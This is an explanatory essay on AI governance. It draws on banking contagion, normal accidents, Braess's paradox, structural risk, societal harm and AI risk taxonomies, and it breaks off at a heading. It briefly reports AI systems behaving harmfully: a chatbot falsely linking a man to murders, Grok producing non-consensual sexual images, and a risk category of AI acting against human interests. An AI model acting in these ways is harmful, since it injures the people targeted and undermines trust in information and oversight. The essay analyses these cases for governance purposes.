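# Systemic Risks and Unintended Consequences of AI as Grounds for Governance

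## What do "systemic risk" and "unintended consequence" mean?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market, a court system or a power grid, breaks down or degrades, rather than just one of its parts. The term comes from banking, but researchers and lawmakers now also apply it to artificial intelligence. Many of them argue that wide use of AI can damage markets, institutions or public life even when each product works as intended and nobody means harm. They conclude that governments have a reason to regulate AI beyond policing faulty products. Such damage is usually an unintended consequence, which is an effect that the people acting did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it.

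Both terms are older than the debate about AI, and people use both loosely. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, and sociologists were writing about unintended consequences in the 1930s. Many of the questions they argued about have come up again with AI.

### How one bank's failure reaches others

A bank keeps only a small part of its customers' deposits as cash, often less than five percent, and lends out most of the rest. If enough depositors panic and withdraw their money at once, even a bank with good loans can run out of cash and default. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) treats such a run as the classic starting point of a systemic crisis. Banks also lend to each other, hold deposits with each other and settle payments through shared systems, so a default at one bank causes losses at several others.

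*What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) describes how one bank's failure can cause others. Bank A fails to repay Bank B. If B loses more than its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), it defaults on what it owes Bank C, and the same test then applies to C and each bank after it. A bank fails only if λE > K, where E is the amount it lent to the failed bank, λ is the fraction it will never get back, and K is its capital. For example, a bank that lent 10 million to a failed bank and loses 40 percent of it has lost 4 million. If it has 8 million in capital, it survives and the chain stops, but if it has only 3 million, it fails and passes losses on. Long chains are more likely when banks have little capital and when failures happen fast, because the next bank then has no time to protect itself.

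Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", and their definition became one of the most cited. The sign of systemic risk is that most or all of the parts move together. Kaufman and Scott found economists using the term in three ways. Some meant a big shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others meant a chain reaction from A to B to C. Still others meant what Kaufman and Scott call a common shock, which can spread even between banks that owe each other nothing. When one bank fails, depositors and lenders pull their money out of banks that seem to have similar exposures, including sound ones, until they have worked out which banks are sound.

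The evidence that one bank's failure would set off a chain of others was weaker than the fear of it. Kaufman and Scott report a simulation of US interbank lending in early 1998. If the largest borrower had failed and its creditors had lost 40 percent of what they lent it, between two and six other banks would have failed, together holding less than 1 percent of bank assets. At a 5 percent loss rate, none would have. Kaufman and Scott also looked at Continental Illinois, which was the seventh-largest US bank when it failed in 1984 and held money from nearly 2,300 other banks. The government protected every creditor, so nobody could observe how many of those banks would otherwise have failed. Congressional staff calculated that even a loss of 60 cents on the dollar would have made only 27 of them insolvent. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble at one American bank did spread, but almost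 only to banks with the same or similar exposures.

All of that predates 2008, so it can't show how the later crisis spread. Even for the Great Depression, when about 2,000 US banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933, the role of contagion is disputed. Schwarcz cites one estimate that contagion and chains of illiquidity caused a third to a half of the failures, and another study that attributes most of them to causes within the banks.

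### The term after 2008

Schwarcz was writing as the subprime mortgage crisis unfolded. He quoted Kaufman's (1996) *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, which defines systemic risk as the probability of "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. Some later authors credit this definition to Schwarcz himself. He compared it with two others and objected that the three differed on what triggers the problem and what counts as a bad outcome. His own working definition keeps the chain, allows markets as well as banks to be links in it, and adds that capital becomes more expensive or scarcer as a result.

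Schwarcz had in mind cases like Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private investment fund, often trading with borrowed money) that nearly defaulted in 1998. The US Federal Reserve feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to sell at once and that some markets would stop working, so it brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Schwarcz also warned against treating ordinary market downturns as systemic risk, even though they hit nearly everyone, and against using the term uncritically, after the event, as a political label for any large failure.

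The second warning had little effect. The Manhattan Institute's *A Focus on 'Systemic Risk' Is Unlikely to End Well* criticizes how constantly politicians and regulators have invoked systemic risk since the crisis. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created one body to collect data on systemic risk and another, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to act on the data. The same year, the European Union defined systemic risk in law as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy (quoted in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh's *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025).

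VanHoose (2011), in *Systemic Risks and Macroprudential Bank Regulation*, pointed out that the new American regulators had to act without a consensus on how to define or measure systemic risk. The economist John Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, wanted a clear definition in order to limit bailouts, so that the government would have no reason to rescue a firm whose failure did not meet it. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* called Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far, but asked whether anyone could use it to tell if the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, had put the system at risk of "breakdown". The same question applies to a court system or a public debate, where there is no agreed measure of breakdown either.

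### Normal accidents

Economists mostly asked how losses spread, while the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why small failures in some technologies become major accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways their designers and operators did not expect. Tight coupling means that parts are so closely connected that a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can intervene. No part is perfect, so small failures will always happen. Occasionally, two or more combine in a way nobody planned for, and tight coupling spreads the damage faster than people can repair it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal", even though they are rare, because the system's structure makes them inevitable.

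Perrow's example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. Pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. As cooling water escaped, the staff thought the system was getting too full, so they cut back the emergency supply and uncovered the core. In his encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any of them alone.

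A system needs both tight coupling and complex interactions to be prone to this kind of failure. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways, and people can understand why it fails. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it has enough slack for someone to stand in for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

A rival school, High Reliability Theory, relies on training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. The NRC's view is closer to this one, as it blames a mix of personnel error, poor design and failed components, and says that better training, equipment and oversight have since reduced the risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. This summary of his work comes from Perrow, who is himself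 a party to the debate.

A better reason for caution is that Perrow himself did not count the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Chernobyl explosion, the Bhopal chemical leak or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as accidents of this type. He judged that in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The theory therefore covers a small class of disasters, and anyone who puts an AI-driven market or power grid in that class has to show that it has both properties. Perrow did suggest global financial markets and software failures as newer candidates.

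### Unintended is not the same as unforeseen

The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made things worse. The standard account of how purposeful action goes astray is an article that the sociologist Robert K. Merton published in 1936, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton gave five reasons:

- **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge to predict the result, sometimes because getting it would take more time or effort than they can spare.
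- **Error.** They misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- **Immediate interest.** They want the direct result so much that they disregard the others.
- **Basic values.** They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that wore away the ascetic life behind them.
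- **Predictions that defeat themselves.** A public forecast changes the behaviour it is about. Marx predicted growing misery among workers, and Merton thought that this had helped to spur the labour organising that made the prediction less true.

Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, which he did not think had to be bad. Later writers often use "unintended" instead, which blurs the difference between whether the actor aimed at an effect and whether the actor foresaw it.

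Perrow tells the story of a large reinsurance company that found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property. It hired more traders and cut its inspectors, who no longer had time to rate properties properly and signed up riskier ones. More fires and explosions followed. The trading profits more than covered the company's losses, and the public bore the cost of the extra accidents. Presumably nobody at the company wanted fires, but they would have been easy to foresee.

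The difference matters for policy because research and testing can help with effects that nobody has foreseen, but do little about effects that a company already expects and has no reason to avoid. Governments produce unintended consequences too. Kaufman and Scott note that critics have accused bank regulators of adding to the risk they were supposed to reduce.

### Applying the idea to AI

The comparison with banking is based largely on a feature of recent AI, the general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task and which companies build into many different products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) credits the EU's AI Act of 2024 with making the concept a legal one. The Act describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The same language model may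 power a customer service chatbot, a tool for sorting job applications and a program that summarises medical notes. Schwab and colleagues stress that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model acquired in training. An inspector who looks at one application won't see everything the model can do, or how many other products share its weaknesses.

Hacker and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, made the most careful attempt so far to say when a risk from AI becomes systemic. They collected older definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

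- **Scale.** The harm reaches a large part of the system.
- **Collective harm.** The damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer, as when an institution stops doing its job.
- **Possible irreversibility.** People may not be able to undo it.
- **Complexity.** The parts depend on each other, so effects cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues illustrate their use of these terms with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. ChatGPT wrongly connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but they would not call the risk systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. In their view, it becomes systemic when falsehoods are so common that people lose trust in sources of information, including evidence in court.

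They also separate four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the trouble arises | Example from Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products rely on one model and share its faults | A leading language model gives biased outputs, which carry over into hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models fail in the same way at the same time | Financial institutions use models trained on similar data, which react alike under stress and make a market more volatile |
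| Model within a platform | A platform's reach or feedback loops amplify what the model does | Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale |
| Model within an institution | An institution builds the model into decisions with high stakes | Predictive policing software carries past bias into decisions about where to send police |

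The first two rows look more like Kaufman and Scott's common shock than like falling dominoes. The hiring tool and the lending tool both go wrong because they share a component, not because the first brings down the second. Banks with similar exposures get into trouble together in much the same way. If the banking record is any guide, trouble is more likely to spread this way than from one failure to the next.

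The criteria leave a lot to judgment. Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any of them, and all three contentious cases they test (large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage) meet them. Because the criteria have not yet excluded anything, they are more useful as a checklist than as a way to rule risks out.

### A narrow sense and a broad one

Writers on AI use "systemic risk" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is a failure that spreads through connections, as in Kaufman's chain of losses. In the broad sense, it is any large effect on society, however it comes about.

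Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, note that the term comes from finance but start from the broad sense, in which a risk is systemic if a misbehaving system could harm the values, assets or goods of a large part of society. This covers both a sudden blackout in an AI-run power grid and the slow growth of polarisation on social media. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a meaning somewhere between the two senses, in which systemic risk arises from the interactions of AI systems with each other and with markets, democratic institutions and social networks, even when every system works as designed. The broad sense also overlaps with two related ideas, structural risk (a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions) and societal harm (damage to an interest that society holds in common).

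Some disputes about AI are partly disputes about the word "systemic". Hacker and colleagues count AI's heavy use of electricity and water as a systemic risk. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, treat it mainly as a direct footprint and keep "systemic" for harms that arise as AI becomes part of the economy and that spread through feedbacks. One of their examples is the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains lead people to use more of a resource. The two groups could agree on how much power a data centre uses and still disagree about whether that use is a systemic risk.

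The AI Act gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning tied to the most capable general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues find this too narrow, since older and smaller models can also do widespread harm. They cite other scholars who compare the Act with financial regulation and object that its "systemic" label reflects precaution under uncertainty more than any identified threat to a system's stability.

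The two senses also call for different evidence. A claim in the narrow sense requires identifying the connections and showing that failure can spread along them, as researchers tried to do by simulating interbank lending. Even then, a cascade among a few trading programs may not matter much to anyone else. In the broad sense the connections matter less, and the hard part is showing that the effect on society is large and that AI caused it. Evidence of such an effect does not show that a failure would cascade.

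## How does a systemic risk differ from a harm caused by one product?

A system can get worse without any part of it failing. In 1968, for example, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's trip longer.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from one town to another. One route goes through village A and the other through village B. Each route has a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many cars are on it, and a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some would switch to it. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

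Now the road agency opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. Drivers can take the narrow road to A, cross to B and take the other narrow road into town. The first driver to do this needs about 40 minutes, so others follow. When 2,500 drivers use the shortcut and 1,500 remain on the route through B, the shortcut takes 25 + 40 = 65 minutes, which is no better than before the link opened. But the other 1,500 now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, so they switch too. All 4,000 drivers then use both narrow roads and need 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since a route with a wide road would take 85 minutes.

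No car or map is defective, and every driver picks the fastest route available, yet everyone loses 15 minutes. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) treats route choice as a game because each driver's best route depends on the congestion the others cause. A driver who gave up the shortcut would add five minutes to their own trip and save each of the others less than a second. If all the drivers agreed to avoid the shortcut, each would save 15 minutes, but any one driver could then save almost 25 more by using it again. The road agency can solve the problem by closing the shortcut.

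If travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third. In one real case that looks similar, traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, although this alone can't show that the same mechanism was at work.

### The last step in the causal chain

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea that AI could do harm in a similar way. At the time, most people working on AI policy divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video of a politician. An accident means a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

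Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing the culprits. The chain is often much longer, and governments could step in earlier.

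Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was the outbreak of the First World War. European armies relied on railways to mobilise, and the train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a huge war even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. The example is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it, because historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

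They also suggest a test, which is to imagine that one agent had behaved differently. The risk of misuse or an accident would often have gone away if the malicious user had lost access to the system or the engineer had been more careful. A structural risk would have stayed about the same, because other people face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off.

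Braess's drivers meet this test because no single driver can fix the traffic. But the road agency can, and it is an agent too, so the test only works if it excludes whoever controls the conditions under which everyone else acts. Within a country, that is usually a government or regulator. Between countries, there may be nobody in that position, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect structural risks to be harder to manage there.

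Structural risk can arise in two ways. The first is that AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side knowing that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis. AI might play no part in the fighting, but it would still have made the war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also mention less dramatic possibilities, such as markets with fewer competitors, workers losing their jobs to machines and people losing privacy.

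Existing incentives also affect how people build and use AI, so what looks like an accident may have started with commercial pressure. For instance, before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber's engineers switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural risks often call for norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together. This requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what counts as a violation, a way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violators. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries sometimes achieve this.

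### Most failures have several causes

One objection is that these categories overlap. Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, agrees with most of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument but treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. The Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers made a bad decision, and partly structural, because they had incentives to make it. Misuse can also have a structural cause, as when researchers release a language model to improve their reputation and someone uses it to spread misinformation.

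On this view, the better questions are how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help. Asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes little sense. Some risks still involve no malice or incompetence. Clarke's examples include the nuclear scenario and the loss of privacy.

In a later reply to a reader, Clarke was more sceptical of the categories and thought they mostly added confusion. When something goes wrong, the cause is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. Another commenter on the post suggested a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. This scale distinguishes unintended effects from unforeseen ones. The reinsurance company in Perrow's story, which cut its inspectors and got more fires, did not want the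 fires but was at least negligent.

The AI researcher David Krueger objected more strongly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that calling something an accident excuses developers who should have known better. He also finds "misuse" misleading, because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

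Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the words suggested the opposite to him. He said people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wanted to keep a way of saying whether the people who switched on a dangerous AI had wanted the outcome.

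I think Shah's point matters for regulation, because a company could use "structural" as an excuse.

 Competition may explain why a company cut corners, but it does not show that the company had no choice.

Kilian (2024) tried to turn the structural perspective back into a set of categories in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. Some risks start with social conditions, as when a race between companies leads one of them to release an unsafe model. Others start with an AI system that changes society, such as an algorithm that selects what people see on social media. Kilian adds feedback loops, in which each side's reaction makes the problem worse. For example, distrust between the United States and China leads to export controls and more investment in military AI, which create more distrust. He identifies trust, power and incentives as the forces behind these risks.

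Kilian admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others. The classification is also very broad. He counts using AI to design a bioweapon as a structural risk because AI makes such weapons easier to develop, even though stopping the person responsible would prevent that particular attack. If structural risk includes cases like this, it is no longer distinct from misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is more useful than the categories because it shows whether correcting one person or company would be enough to prevent the harm.

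### Harm to individuals, groups and society

Zwetsloot and Dafoe focus on what causes a risk, while the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha focuses on who suffers from it. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds of harm according to whose interest is set back.

Her example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the system leads to discrimination against one person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group, whose members may not know each other. Societal harm affects even people the system never scans, including white people, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

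One could object that societal harm is also just the sum of many small losses to people who care about equality. Smuha says it goes beyond any such sum, but she supports this mainly with examples. Either way, someone the system never scanned usually has no right to sue over it, however much they care about equality.

Even the people directly affected often can't or won't go to court, and Smuha gives three reasons. The first is a knowledge gap, because people may not know that an AI system harmed them or may be unable to prove it. The second is a threshold problem, where the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. The third is what she calls the egocentrism problem, where people agree to a practice because they benefit from it, even if it harms others. For example, someone might share their data in return for a free app, and a political campaign might then use that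 data to manipulate other voters who never agreed to this.

Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many separate actions, so it is hard to say who caused it, and there may be no single cause. Smuha describes this problem at three levels: several companies may have built parts of the system, several people in an organisation may have shaped how it is used, and many organisations may be using similar systems at once.

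Environmental law faces similar difficulties. A factory's pollution may hurt people in other countries or future generations, while those who live nearby don't know or don't care about it. European law therefore does not rely only on victims to bring lawsuits, and Smuha proposes borrowing three of its tools for AI:

- Public oversight, including a mandatory impact assessment. A public agency that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and let people comment on it. Independent auditors could check the system once it was running.
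- Public monitoring. A new or existing body would collect independent information about how AI affects society, much as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
- Rights that belong to everyone. People could request information about AI systems that public authorities use, take part in decisions about them and challenge unlawful decisions in court, all without having to show that they had suffered harm themselves.

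Monitoring would narrow the knowledge gap, and a right to sue without showing personal harm would help when the victims have consented or lost very little. But the rule of law is much harder to measure than an oil spill, so Smuha suggests breaking it down into more concrete elements, as existing international indexes do. She says that she did not examine where environmental law falls short. She also notes that many of these harms are not unique to AI, so rules that cover other technologies too may sometimes work better.

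### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Product-level harm affects identifiable people and is traceable to a defect in one product or to one use of it. The table shows how it typically differs from systemic risk.

| | Product-level harm | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Identifiable people, sometimes a very large number | Anyone who depends on the market, institution or public good, including people who never used the product |
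| Cause | A defect in one product, or one use of it | Connections, shared weaknesses or incentives, even if every product works as intended |
| Detectability before release | Often good, if testers use realistic conditions | Usually poor, because the effect depends on how many people use the product and how others respond |
| Legal remedy | Compensation, a recall or a penalty for the company | Public oversight, monitoring and a right to challenge decisions without showing personal harm |
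| Who can fix it | Usually the maker or the user | Usually a regulator, or many companies or governments acting together |

Braess's network shows why testing before release can miss a systemic problem. If the road agency had first tried the link with only 2,000 drivers, their trips would have fallen from 55 minutes to 40, and the agency would have called the trial a success. With N drivers, up to 4,500, a trip takes N/200 + 45 minutes without the link and N/50 minutes with it. These times are equal at 3,000 drivers, so within this range the link shortens everyone's trip below that number and lengthens it above.

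The agency could have calculated this in advance, but the calculation requires knowing how travel times depend on traffic and how drivers choose their routes. For most uses of AI, nobody has a model of people's responses that is nearly as simple or reliable.

### Hard cases

Suppose a faulty phone update overcharges a billion users by one dollar each. The total loss is a billion dollars, but this is still product-level harm because the victims are identifiable and the maker can correct the single defect and refund the money. In Smuha's terms, the harm is collective, since it is the sum of the users' losses. Her threshold problem applies here too, because hardly anyone would sue over a dollar. The failure of individual lawsuits is therefore not enough to show that a harm is systemic.

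Suppose the update stops all of those phones from making payments on the same afternoon. Shops lose sales, suppliers don't get paid, and people who have never owned the phone suffer as well. The cause is still one defect in one product, but the harm spreads through the payment system. Fixing the defect the next day would not undo the losses. If the businesses in the system depend on each other closely enough, most of the damage may happen before anyone can respond.

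Faults in a widely shared AI model raise the same difficulty. Hacker and colleagues count them as systemic, but they might not be structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since the developer could correct the model for everyone. Conversely, the Uber crash involved one car that killed one person, but the pressures behind the decision extended well beyond that car.

Harm from a dominant social media platform is harder to classify. Suppose its algorithm works as designed but makes public debate worse. If users stayed after the company changed the algorithm, the company could solve the problem alone. If they left for a competitor with a more addictive feed, the harm would return, and only a rule that covered both companies would help. Examining the algorithm would not show whether users would stay or leave.

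These cases show that a societal harm can have a single cause and that a harm to one person can have a structural cause. To decide whether ordinary product rules are enough, a regulator needs to know how far the harm could spread and whether the company responsible could stop it alone.

### Is risk a property of an AI system?

Many AI laws and guidelines sort systems by risk and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this approach wrongly treats risks as "attributes of systems". In his view, risk comes from interactions among models, companies, users and the rules themselves. A rule also changes how companies behave, so it may move harm elsewhere without reducing it.

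Paz illustrates this with an invented case. A regulator classifies AI for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and requires bias audits and human oversight. Companies respond by splitting each system into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, such as a filter, a recommendation tool and a final review. The auditors find nothing wrong with any single part, but together the parts still discriminate, and the human reviewers mostly rely on what the filter lets through. Meanwhile, smaller companies that can't afford to comply leave the market.

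This could happen, and Paz says that it has happened repeatedly, but he gives no real example. A regulator could also respond by auditing the hiring decision as a whole, however many parts the company used to make it. Paz doubts that better risk assessments would be enough, because companies would adapt again. He recommends simulating rules in advance and revising them as their effects become clear. He accepts that the usual approach works reasonably well when cause and effect are stable.

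The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes a similar argument using Hurricane Katrina. The levee failure led to the construction of a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees would not fix, had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay warns that AI companies may likewise reduce the hazards in their own products without anyone checking whether people suffer less harm overall. It recommends starting with the harm and working back through the technology and the institutions around it.

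One way to do this is to assess a particular use of AI instead of the software alone, as US guidance to federal agencies requires. This would deal with Paz's example, because the hiring process would count as one use even if a company divided the software into four parts. It would help less with systemic risk, because a hospital can check how its own doctors use a diagnostic tool but can't see what happens when most other hospitals adopt the same one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that organisations deploying AI should assess the risks of their own uses, not systemic risks, and that policymakers should map the wider system and bring in outside experts.

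It still makes sense to base some rules on the properties of a product, because a company can then find out in advance what it has to do. A rule that depended on how many other companies later bought similar software would be much harder to follow. Product rules can therefore work alongside monitoring of the wider system. In Braess's example, the road agency has to count the cars even if a builder has made sure that the link is safe to drive on.

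## Which systemic risks does the research literature name?

Researchers have published dozens of lists of AI risks, and they often disagree about which risks to call systemic. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) collected systemic risks from academic writing, which they describe as the first systematic attempt to do so. Their list ranges from unemployment to nuclear weapons and the suffering of AI systems.

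### How Uuk and colleagues built their list

The reviewers searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover most academic fields, and MyHein, which covers law. Every search required a term for AI. One version also accepted any document that contained a word like "systemic" and a word like "risk", even if the two were far apart. A stricter version required a phrase such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" or "societal impact". In a trial, they judged 24.8 percent of the stricter version's results relevant, compared with 13.4 percent for the looser one, so they used the stricter one.

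The search returned 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, and three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts. They then checked 112 documents thoroughly and kept 86. They included reports and working papers but excluded blogs, newspapers and anything not in English. They drew 13 categories of risk from the documents they kept.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
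| Control | AI that acts against human interests |
| Democracy | Weaker democratic processes and less trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Bias and inequality on a large scale |
| Economy | Job losses, inequality, financial instability |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight |
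| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on what people read and believe |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships |
| Power | Military, economic or political power in the hands of those who control AI |
| Security | Cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI that makes nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons more dangerous |

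Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, meaning things that cause or contribute to the harm. They include abilities of AI models, such as persuading people or making pathogens more lethal, and weaknesses, such as biased training data. The list also includes competition between companies and between countries, laws that lag behind the technology, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it). A few sources concern the harm itself, which may be too subtle or slow for anyone to notice.

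The categories and the sources overlap. For example, poor governance is a category and slow regulation is a source. "Irreversible change" is arguably not a separate kind of harm, since damage to democracy or the environment could be irreversible.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event. This differs greatly from the chain of bank failures that Kaufman had in mind.

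### Why the list is so broad

Much of the breadth comes from how Uuk and colleagues define systemic risk. The AI Act limits the term to risks from the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. Uuk and colleagues adopt this definition but read it as covering large-scale risks to society in general. They also searched for writing on all kinds of AI, not only general-purpose models.

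The review took some of its search terms from the Act and used the Act's examples to help sort its findings. Those examples include major accidents, harm to democratic processes, discrimination and biological weapons. The resemblance between the review's categories and the Act's examples is therefore not independent support for the Act. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the notice for his talk *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* credits him with contributing to the process that put the systemic-risk rules into the Act.

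A bigger limitation is that Uuk and colleagues recorded what authors had written and deliberately did not judge whether it was plausible. They list the categories alphabetically, without showing how many of the 86 documents mention each one. The list therefore doesn't distinguish risks that researchers have measured from risks that somebody has only imagined.

Uuk and colleagues called the taxonomy a first version, based on a rapid reading, and said that a more thorough one was under way. Two years later, it does not seem to have appeared. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (July 2026) still includes the taxonomy in its table of AI risk classifications.

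### A bigger list and a smaller one

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts risks from other people's lists instead of searching the literature for them. It classifies each risk by subject and by cause (whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after release). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 lists. The database now has 1,725 risks from 74 lists.

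The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* classifies risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, none of which is called "systemic". One domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm, has six subdomains: concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human effort, competitive races, governance failure and environmental harm. Two subdomains in other domains also concern whole systems. They are the loss of a shared sense of reality and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact.

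That makes eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third, but their share of the 1,725 entries could be quite different because subdomains may differ in size. Entry counts measure only how often authors name a risk, which may have little to do with how likely it is. Of the 24 definitions, only the one for multi-agent risks mentions cascading failures, which are at the core of systemic risk in the narrow sense.

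Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief for a German think tank, offer a much shorter map with nine risks in three groups:

- **Unreliability:** discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations, and accidents.
- **Misuse:** cybercrime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse.
- **Systemic risks:** economic power concentrated in a few companies, models that spread their developers' values, and change that comes too fast for society to adapt.

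Maham and Küspert define systemic risks by how the harm arises rather than by how large it is. In their account, it arises because a few companies develop the models and everyone else quickly builds them into daily life. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic that could kill millions, Maham and Küspert would call it misuse, while Uuk and colleagues would call it systemic. Sorting by cause seems more useful for choosing a remedy, since a model that refuses to help terrorists does nothing to stop economic power from concentrating.

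### The International AI Safety Report

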